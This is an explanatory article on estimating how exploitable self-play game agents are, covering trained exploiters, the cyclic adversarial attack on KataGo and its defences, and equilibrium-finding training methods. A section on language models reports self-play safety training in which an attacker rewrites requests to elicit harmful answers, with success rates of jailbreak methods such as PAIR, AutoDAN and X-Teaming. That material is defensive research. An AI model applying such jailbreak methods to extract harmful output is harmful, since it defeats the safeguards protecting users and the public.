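1. **Freeze what will actually play.** If the program searches during play, the final games must be against the searching version, even if the exploiter trains on something faster.
2. **State the exploiter's access.** It may have only games to learn from, or the policy's probabilities, or the network's weights. More access makes the search easier without invalidating the bound, because a best response assumes full knowledge of the policy. But the exploiter must not see hidden cards or the policy's random draws. If the program picks one of several past policies before each game, the exploiter has to infer which one it is facing.
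3. **Set the budget relative to the program's own training.** Holeček and Lisý gave each exploiter 3,000 training steps, a tenth of what their final policies had received. They ran ten exploiters per seat, so the whole test used twice as many steps as the policy's training.
4. **Use several seeds and report the best.** In 13-card Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý's estimate for their best method was 0.168 using the strongest exploiter in each seat but only 0.093 using the average one. Different methods are worth trying too. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains two exploiters with different reinforcement learning algorithms, adds a third that looks one step ahead, and keeps whichever scores highest.
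5. **Test both seats.** A policy can be weaker in one of them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploiters in the fighting game Street Fighter beat one self-play method 96% of the time on one side of the screen and 91% on the other.
6. **Measure the chosen exploiter on fresh games.** Suppose an exploiter truly wins half its games, and a researcher tests it over 1,000 games at each of 200 points in training. The best of those results will be about 54% by luck alone. Dewey and colleagues avoided this by averaging the last ten tests.
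7. **Publish the learning curve.** If the exploiter was still improving when training stopped, the true exploitability is probably well above the estimate. A flat curve is less informative, because the exploiter may be stuck.

Holeček and Lisý also check whether the search budget was large enough. An exploiter should score at least as much as the frozen policy scores against itself, because it could copy that policy. If it scores less, the search was too weak, and they mark the result. This happened once when they averaged over exploiters and never when they took the best one.

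The exploiter's learning curve can also distinguish policies with nearly the same exploitability. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with one produced by seven iterations of CFR+. The two policies' exact exploitabilities were 1.00 and 1.01, but the exploiter had more difficulty learning to beat the CFR+ policy.

**Calibration** means running the same exploiter on a smaller game where the exact best-response value is known. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) divides the exploiter's winnings by that value, which makes results comparable across opponents. If an exploiter gets only 60% of the available winnings in Leduc poker, there isn't much reason to trust it in other games. The test policy should be reasonably strong, since nearly anything beats random play, but not so close to equilibrium that tiny errors become large percentages of the available winnings. A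 good result is necessary but not sufficient, since the method that did well in Leduc poker still failed against the stronger chess agents.

### From a win rate to a bound

Suppose an exploiter wins 620 of 1,000 fresh games, with 500 games in each seat and no draws. Its win rate is 0.62, with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000) = 0.0153. The 95% confidence interval is 0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.0153, or 0.590 to 0.650.

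If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, a win rate of p gives an average score of 2p − 1. The exploiter's average is therefore 0.24, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.30. A cautious estimate puts the policy's exploitability at 0.18 or more, and its NashConv at 0.36 or more. The upper end of the interval, 0.30, applies only to this exploiter's long-run average, since a better exploiter might win every game.

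The calculation changes if the exploiter played all 1,000 games in one seat. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the value is 0.667 for the first player and −0.667 for the second. An exploiter that averaged 0.24 in the first seat would score less than an equilibrium player, so its result would not show that the policy is exploitable. The same average in the second seat would put the first-seat policy's exploitability at about 0.91 or more.

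The binomial formula does not apply to games with draws or varying stakes. For these games, the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of games.

### Why ratings and match results are poor substitutes

Training exploiters takes more compute than calculating ratings, but ratings do not measure exploitability. The Elo system gives each player one number and predicts that a player rated d points above another will score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) on average. One number per player cannot represent a cycle, and a player's rating also depends on who else is in the pool. If one player always plays rock, one always plays paper and ten always play scissors, the rock player beats ten of its eleven opponents and gets the top rating, although its exploitability is the highest possible. With only one scissors player, all three ratings would be equal.

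Match results between two strong programs can also be misleading about exploitability. One of Timbers and colleagues' two Go agents won 77% of its games against the other, but before staged training, the exploiter did better against the agent that won more. Solly won 60% of its hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, two OpenAI language models that hardly allowed for bluffing, but lost to its trained exploiter.

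Human opponents are a harder test, particularly if they have time to look for weaknesses. Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, notes that strong Pokémon players beat an earlier self-play agent after adapting to it over a few games. Yu's program won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets on a public ladder, where its rating mostly stayed between 1350 and 1400 but peaked at 1492. Few of the people who happened to play it there had much chance to study it, so Yu also tested it against an informed best response.

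## What trained exploiters have found in strong self-play programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an exploiter that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a self-play Go program that plays far better than any human professional when it searches ahead. Strength against ordinary opponents was therefore not enough to make KataGo hard to exploit, even though Go has no hidden information and so doesn't require players to randomise.

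### Training an exploiter against KataGo

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the search examines before each move. Without search, the 2022 network was comparable to a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

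They froze this network and trained a second one against it, using only the second network's own moves as training data. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. An ordinary program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the exploiter's search used KataGo's network for this. Simulating KataGo's full search at every step would have been too slow, so the exploiter's search usually modeled KataGo as moving without searching.

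Wang and colleagues trained their exploiter in stages, as Timbers and colleagues did in their Go experiments. The exploiter first played against an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, Wang and colleagues switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

Their first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules used here, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The exploiter left stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The exploiter won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

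This arguably exploits a scoring convention more than a weakness at Go. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass when passing might still change the result, and the exploiter lost its next 1,000 games. They trained a new exploiter against the patched program, and it found a weakness unrelated to passing.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack. The exploiter places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it, which joins KataGo's stones into a ring. The exploiter then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points next to it and which the exploiter cannot defend. But KataGo plays elsewhere until the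 exploiter captures the ring and wins.

When KataGo loses to a trained exploiter through a capture, its estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, patched version | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, patched version | 1,052 | 95.7% |
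| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. At ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of its 50 games, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The exploiter used 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help.

The exploiter won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. If it played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95, on a scale where a program that resigned every game would have 1.

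The weakness was much harder to find than that comparison suggests. Training the exploiter took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate of KataGo's compute lowers the figure to 10%. Although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

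The exploiter beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues point out that this is surprising if Go becomes more transitive as skill increases, as Czarnecki and colleagues had argued. Because the exploiter is a very weak player overall, the cycle is not evidence that strong all-round players form cycles among themselves. But results among strong players would never have revealed KataGo's weakness.

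The attack also works on programs that the exploiter never trained against. Without retraining, the exploiter won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs would normally win none. The exploiter's search was also still predicting KataGo's moves, which often differed from these opponents' moves.

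The attack transferred far more successfully when humans carried it out. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. An attacker can therefore learn the method on an open program and use it against one whose network outsiders cannot query.

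### Three defences and the exploiters that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. Each time, they froze the defended program and trained new exploiters against it. The table also includes the undefended 2022 network and an attack by Wang and colleagues on a 2023 network. "Added training" excludes the training of the earlier network an exploiter started from; the last column includes it. A dash means the main results give no figure.

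| Program under attack | Exploiter | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Added training (GPU-days) | Total, as share of the program's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 1,098 | 13% |
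| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 1,701 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 293 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 5,114 over all rounds | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic ("atari") | 81% | 4% | – | 1,237 | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic ("stall") | 91% | – | – | 211 | 9% |
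| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 409 | 467% |

### Hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more variants of the attack.

This training protected KataGo from the attack it had trained on. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against that network, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different ring, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. They thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical, because each gain in the exploiter's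 win rate now took more compute.

The May 2024 network had received about 17 months of this training instead of five, including positions from the newest attacks. An exploiter that started from the May 2023 exploiter needed only 293 more GPU-days to win 75% of games against the May 2024 network. KataGo's network design had also changed, so the two compute figures don't isolate the effect of the extra training. Still, they don't suggest that the compute needed for a new attack was becoming prohibitive.

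The "gift" exploiter found a weakness that does not involve rings, so even a perfect defence against rings would not have stopped it. Its training started from an early version of the original exploiter, saved before the cyclic attack was learned, which left it freer to explore. It steers KataGo into needlessly giving up two stones in a position where KataGo then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and the exploiter uses this to revive a group that was as good as captured. KataGo's network receives the moves forbidden by this rule as part of its input, so it had the information to avoid the mistake. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

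### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that somebody has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the 2022 network and the original exploiter. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the frozen attacker and the rest against itself. That is a far larger share of training against attacks than KataGo used, and it weakened the defender's play. After nine rounds, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one.

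At 256 visits, each new defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the older ones. But the ninth attacker still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits against the final defender. It also beat three earlier defenders that had appeared to hold out against their own attackers, so stopping at one of those rounds would have made the defence look stronger than it was. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those three defenders were no more robust than the last one and that their attackers had got stuck during training.

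They also trained two attackers outside the series, which had never trained against the intermediate defenders. Both found new kinds of cyclic attack and won more than 80% of games at 512 visits, a level of search at which KataGo is already superhuman. With 4,096 visits, the "atari" attacker's win rate fell to 4%. The nine rounds therefore gave real protection to a program that searches enough, at least against these two attackers. The ninth-round attacker, which had far more training, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

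Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, which limited the method. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that more efficient ways of finding varied attacks would help most.

### A transformer instead of convolutions

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all appear to use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. In a vision transformer, distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play to test whether replacing the convolutions would remove the weakness.

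At 32,768 visits the new program played at roughly the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original exploiter, which had not played a transformer before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the new program. The 467% in the table also includes the exploiter's original training, which used about four times as much compute as training the new program.

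That defender had less than 3% of KataGo's training, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a fully trained transformer would hold up. It is better evidence about the cause of the weakness, because the same weakness appeared in a program without convolutions.

### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues report Wu's suggestion that a convolutional network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might break down on large groups. The transformer result counts against convolutions as the sole cause. So does the finding that the transformer misjudges rings even on an 11 by 11 board, where groups cannot grow as large as on the full 19 by 19 board.

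Missing coverage is another possible explanation. A self-play opponent of equal strength has little reason to build the inside of a ring, so it never punishes the mistake during training. Tseng and colleagues suspect this kind of self-play because all the vulnerable programs use it. Wu's positions worked against the original exploiter, which fits this account. But new rings still worked after 17 months of training on rings, when coverage in the simple sense was no longer missing.

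That suggests the defended networks are missing a concept. To a human, the rings built by the May 2024, ninth-round and transformer attackers differ only in details, such as the size of the inside group, and capturing the inside group first defeats all three. (The "atari" attack needs a different but equally simple reply, which is to leave open the last empty point next to one's own stones.) An amateur can find the right reply almost every time, but the defended networks behaved as if each variant were a new problem. Under Tseng and colleagues' standard for robustness, a program fails if an ordinary human could take over a few decisions and reliably rescue a game that the program would lose. None of their defended programs met this standard.

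The networks do respond to rings to some extent, however. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. KataGo's internal activity differed sharply between them in a few channels of layer 26 but hardly at all in layer 25. Training on cyclic positions changed largely the same channels. So the training adjusted the network's response to rings without producing a rule that covered all of them.

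These accounts are compatible. Poor coverage would explain how the mistake survived KataGo's original training, and the lack of a general concept would explain why each repair covered so little. Nobody has yet determined whether the underlying cause is self-play or deep learning in general. Doing so would require a comparably strong Go network trained without self-play.

The latest of these tests used a KataGo network from May 2024, and by August 2026 KataGo had new transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the online Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That description concerns ordinary games, and the older networks were already superhuman in those but still lost to the cyclic attack. The experiment with the smaller transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design removes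 the weakness. Training a new exploiter against the new networks would test whether it does.

### Superhuman on a ladder

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) base the claim in their title, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, on results against people. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs by playing its current self. It used no human games, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

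The agent then played on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues say they call it superhuman on the basis of these records, which is a fair use of the word.

The paper reports no exploiter trained against the agent, so the agent's exploitability is unknown. The ladder results don't give even a lower bound above zero, because an opponent would have to win more than half its games and the better of the two human results is a win rate of 36%. The player who lost 189 games had 256 games in which to look for a weakness in a fixed network, but KataGo was in public use for years before a trained exploiter found the cyclic attack.

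Straka and colleagues do take one step that might help, which is to play with a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations. They suggest that the averaged network retains the ability to handle opponents that the latest network no longer meets. At the end of training, it was 32 Elo points ahead of the latest network, which corresponds to scoring about 55% against it. But this result is against one closely related opponent, and the convergence theorems for average policies do not apply because averaging a network's weights is not the same as averaging its policies.

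A proper test should be feasible. Training the agent took 28 GPU-days. The original attack on KataGo needed a tenth of the compute used to train KataGo, and the same share here would be less than three GPU-days. The training code and a fast simulator are already public.

### Language models that attack and defend

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also apply self-play to language model safety in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, where one model plays both sides of a zero-sum game. As the attacker, it rewrites a request to elicit either a harmful answer or a refusal of something harmless. It then replies as the defender, and a separate model judges the result.

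Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe against every possible prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0 and that the judge gives unsafe answers a negative score. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. The attacker cannot lower that average by switching prompts, so every prompt gives the defender at least 0. Like the theorems about self-play in games, this result applies to a policy that has reached an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that reaching one exactly is difficult in practice.

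They therefore tested the trained defenders against three automated attackers they had not used in training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after self-play for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size (parameters) | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
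| 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every figure fell, so the defence also helps against attackers that were not used in training. But X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded more than 60% of the time against all three models, so the defenders are a long way from the equilibrium in the theorem.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, retested the 7-billion-parameter defender with PAIR and found a smaller improvement. Self-play had reduced PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 37.2%, a drop of about a sixth, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured a drop of more than a third. Paulus and colleagues also tested an attacker they had trained against a different defender. With ten attempts at each request, it succeeded on 55.6% of requests before self-play and 40.9% after. An attacker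 trained against this defender might do better.

Paulus and colleagues blame part of the weakness on the design of the game. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender, and that a zero-sum reward lets the attacker win by provoking gibberish. Their method uses two separate models with rewards that are not exact opposites. PAIR succeeded against its defender only 7.2% of the time, but those two changes may not be the main reason. On a fixed set of attacks, 16.8% succeeded against Liu and colleagues' defender, 14.9% against a version that differed from Liu and colleagues' method mainly in those two respects, and 4.7% against Paulus and colleagues' defender. Most of the gain on that test therefore came from other changes, such as having the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one separately.

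## Choosing a training method that lowers exploitability

In plain self-play, policies cycle because each learner trains against the other's latest policy. The main training methods break this cycle in different ways. Fictitious play and double oracle train against mixtures of earlier policies. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done. Regularised policy gradients pull every update towards a reference policy. The largest comparison so far found that ordinary policy gradients did as well as the specialised methods or better in games with hidden information, although researchers had long regarded them as unsound there.

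### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, whose average policy converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, has each player repeat one step:

πₜ₊₁ = best response to average(π₁, …, πₜ)

The table shows the method applied to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win with rock counts double. The equilibrium is rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. Both players start with rock and, because the game is symmetric, always choose the same move. If the average policy plays rock, paper and scissors with frequencies r, p and s, then rock earns 2s − p against it, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − 2r.

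| Round | Move added | Average (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Paper | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | 2/7, 3/7, 2/7 | 1/7 |
| 8 | Rock | 3/8, 3/8, 1/4 | 1/8 |

This run benefits from a favorable tie-breaking rule. When two moves tie for best response, the player picks the one it did not just use. Under the opposite rule, exploitability after 16 rounds is 1/4 instead of 1/16. The player also has to deploy the average of its responses, because the latest one (always rock) still has exploitability 1.

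In a large game, finding each best response means solving a reinforcement learning problem. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, trains two networks at the same time. One learns a best response by Q-learning, and the other approximates the average policy by imitating the first network's past behaviour. The method still tends to need many rounds.

### Double oracle and PSRO

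Fictitious play gives every past response equal weight, including the poor ones from early training. Double oracle instead works out which mixture of the existing policies is an equilibrium among themselves, and trains the next policy against that. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), from Lanctot and colleagues, is the version for deep reinforcement learning:

1. Give each player one policy, usually a random one.
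2. Play every policy of player 1 against every policy of player 2, and record the average scores in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a move means choosing a policy, and compute a mixture for each player.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture, with one draw per game.
5. Add the new policies to the table and return to step 2.

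At the end, the program plays from its own mixture in the same way. The mixture chosen in step 3 determines the method. An equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, equal weights give fictitious play, and all the weight on the newest policy gives repeated best responses, which cycle. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every policy a minimum probability, because a policy trained only against equilibrium mixtures may not learn to play in situations those mixtures never reach.

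With exact best responses, double oracle must reach an equilibrium in a finite game, since at worst it adds every deterministic policy. Exploitability can rise before it gets there. Suppose both players in the biased game start with paper, which has exploitability 1. The best response is scissors, which beats paper, so both players always play scissors at the equilibrium of the two-move game. That policy has exploitability 2 because rock wins double against scissors. Adding rock completes the game, and exploitability drops to 0.

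*Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) points out that this matters because designers usually stop PSRO long before it finishes. The paper's "anytime" version of PSRO picks the mixture that does best against an unrestricted opponent. In the example, it would play paper and scissors half the time each, for an exploitability of 1/2. With this version, exploitability never rises from one round to the next if the calculations are exact.

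PSRO may still need a great many policies. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the table alone, and any number N, there is a symmetric game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add all N strategies first. Filling the table also takes more evaluation games as policies are added, since K policies per player need K² pairings. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes these games and reports a better combination of exploitability and running time than earlier PSRO variants in Leduc poker and Goofspiel.

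### Leagues with dedicated exploiters

A league is a looser arrangement that suits very large games. Many agents train in parallel against a shared pool of current and past agents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, included exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, which then trained against them. McAleer and colleagues class AlphaStar as a form of PSRO, while Rudolph and colleagues list it under fictitious play.

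League training has not been proven to converge, and how well it protects an agent depends on which weaknesses its exploiters find. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go were a small league, and attackers from outside it still found new ways to win.

The rule for keeping league members also matters. *AlphaExploitem* uses a "K-best" league, in which a new version of the agent replaces the lowest-rated member if its rating is higher. This rule keeps strong all-round opponents, but it would probably discard an agent like the Go exploiter, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. A league meant to lower exploitability should keep an opponent for as long as it beats the main agent, whatever its rating.

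### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) asks, at every information set, how much better each action would have done than the current policy. The counterfactual value v(I, a) of action a at information set I is the player's payoff from taking a there. It is weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to I, but not by the player's own earlier choices. On each pass, CFR adds up the differences:

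R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I)

where v(I) is the value of the current policy. The next policy plays each action in proportion to its total R if that is positive, and never plays actions with negative totals. If no total is positive, it plays all actions equally often.

Suppose both players act at random in Kuhn poker, and player 1 has passed with the queen and now faces a bet. The opponent holds the jack or the king, each with weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Calling is worth 2/12 − 2/12 = 0, and folding is worth −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. The random policy averages −1/12, so calling has a regret of +1/12 and folding has a regret of −1/12. On the next iteration, player 1 always calls here.

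Keeping regret low at every information set keeps it low for the whole game, so the players' average policies converge to equilibrium. CFR+ speeds this up by resetting negative regret totals to zero, so an action can return quickly once it becomes useful. Discounted CFR instead shrinks old totals, multiplying the positive ones by (t − 1)^α/((t − 1)^α + 1) on pass t. With α = 2, this halves them on the second pass but removes only about 1% on the eleventh, so the bad early policies soon have little effect.

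The basic method visits the whole game tree on every pass and stores a number for every action at every information set. Sampled versions play out single games and divide each result by the probability of sampling it. In long games these probabilities are tiny, so the estimates vary widely and a neural network has trouble learning from them. ESCHER, a neural version from 2023, avoids the division by learning the values of positions. But it has to explore with uniformly random actions, which rarely follow the lines of play that matter.

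### Regularised policy gradients

A policy gradient method adjusts a network directly, making actions that turned out well more likely. It needs no table of opponents and no average policy, but without a correction it cycles. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) shows the correction most clearly. At each information set, the new policy is the π that maximises

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here E[q(A)] is the average value of an action drawn from π, so this term improves the score against the current opponent. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two policies. The term with α pulls π towards a fixed reference policy ρ, the "magnet", which is usually uniform play. The last term keeps π close to the current policy πₜ, and a larger step size η allows larger changes. With a uniform magnet, the solution is

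πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × exp(η q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

If α is 0, this is the multiplicative weights rule, and the policy spirals away from equilibrium. A positive α flattens the policy slightly at each step, which can make it spiral inward instead. The table shows the biased game with α = 1 and η = 1/2. Both players again use the same policy, which mostly plays rock at the start.

| Update | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
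|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Limit | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The exploitability after eight updates is about the same as with fictitious play, but here it belongs to the latest policy, so the designer can deploy that policy directly. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the policy settles between the equilibrium and uniform play, and more training won't bring it closer to equilibrium. With a weaker pull, the policy settles nearer to equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0.065 for α = 0.2 and 0.017 for α = 0.05. But a weaker pull also needs smaller steps. With α = 0.05 and η still at 1/2, the policy spirals outwards again. Designers therefore usually start with a strong pull and weaken it during training.

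Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, has similar parts. It improves the expected score and limits the size of each update. It usually also adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and so acts much like a uniform magnet. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) uses a snapshot of the policy as its magnet and replaces the snapshot periodically. Straka and colleagues note that both MMD and R-NaD have reached top-level play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The convergence proofs for these methods cover policies stored as tables, so neural versions still need testing.

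### The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues

Because MMD resembles PPO, Rudolph and colleagues asked whether ordinary policy gradients had ever been tested fairly. Published comparisons usually included PPO only as a weak baseline. MMD also works best with much more entropy regularisation than single-agent problems need, so earlier researchers may never have tried suitable settings.

The study compared seven algorithms on the five exp-a-spiel games. It tested 50 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and game, with three seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. To keep lucky seeds from skewing the comparison, it then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the study took more than 345,000 CPU hours.

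| Algorithm | Family | Exploitability compared with the generic policy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | Generic policy gradient | Lowest overall, and roughly equal to each other |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a snapshot magnet | Close or equal in a few cases, usually worse |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close or equal in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Poor in most games; sometimes found an equilibrium in Dark Hex |
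| ESCHER | CFR | Much worse in every game |

PPG (phasic policy gradient) is a close relative of PPO. Head-to-head matches gave much the same ranking.

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not shown that their hypothesis is true. Four of the five games are very similar. They tested one variant from each specialised family, and for NFSP and PSRO they used the original version, although dozens of later ones exist. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps.

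The starting settings may also have favoured the policy gradient methods. Most hyperparameters were random multiples of the defaults in each algorithm's code, but for PPO, PPG and MMD, the default entropy coefficient came from the original MMD paper, which had already tested MMD on two of the five games. The search for the other methods had no comparable advantage, though this does not make the result wrong, since a designer can use the same coefficient.

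### Replies from the other families

The best reply on behalf of PSRO is that it has improved and needs longer runs. Zhang and colleagues' Global PSRO trains several candidate policies in each round. It estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be with each candidate included, and keeps the most useful one. In 13-card Goofspiel, they estimated the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the trained policies could achieve:

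| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with equilibrium mixtures | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| Best of the other variants at each point | 0.244 | 0.132 |

Even standard PSRO improved threefold between the two columns, so it may still have been improving at the limit of 10 million steps. But the measure assumes that the designer finds the best mixture, which makes PSRO look slightly better than it is. The baselines were all other forms of PSRO and did not include a tuned policy gradient method.

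Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, make the corresponding case for regret minimisation. Earlier neural methods imitated the original CFR or a simple variant. Their two methods imitate faster variants that discount and clip old regrets, and use a learned value function to reduce sampling noise. Across eight games, the new methods usually converged faster than earlier neural CFR methods. In a larger poker game, they won an average of 11.6 and 11.3 chips per match against five rule-based players, while two older neural CFR methods lost 7.8 and 2.0. The eight-game comparison also included two policy gradient methods, which did badly in all but the simplest games, but both date from 2018 and neither was PPO or MMD.

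So neither side has tested its best method against the other's best. Policy gradient methods have also improved. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces VRPO, which had more than 15% lower exploitability than PPO, PPG and MMD in three of the five benchmark games, using about 5% more computation. *NashPG* (2025), another regularised policy gradient, also uses exp-a-spiel for exact scores. If PSRO and CFR variants were scored the same way, the dispute would be fairly easy to settle.

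For now, tuned PPO or MMD is the sensible first method to try in a large game with hidden information. Both are simple and produce a single network, and other families of methods have yet to outperform them in a comparison where both sides were tuned.

### A magnet that moves

A uniform magnet pulls towards every action equally, including useless ones. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, replace it with a running average of the network's own weights:

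θ_magnet ← (1 − τ) θ_magnet + τ θ

where θ stands for the current weights and τ is a small number. As the policy learns to avoid a bad action, the magnet gradually stops recommending it. Policies from earlier in a cycle still influence the average, which discourages the learner from committing to one move.

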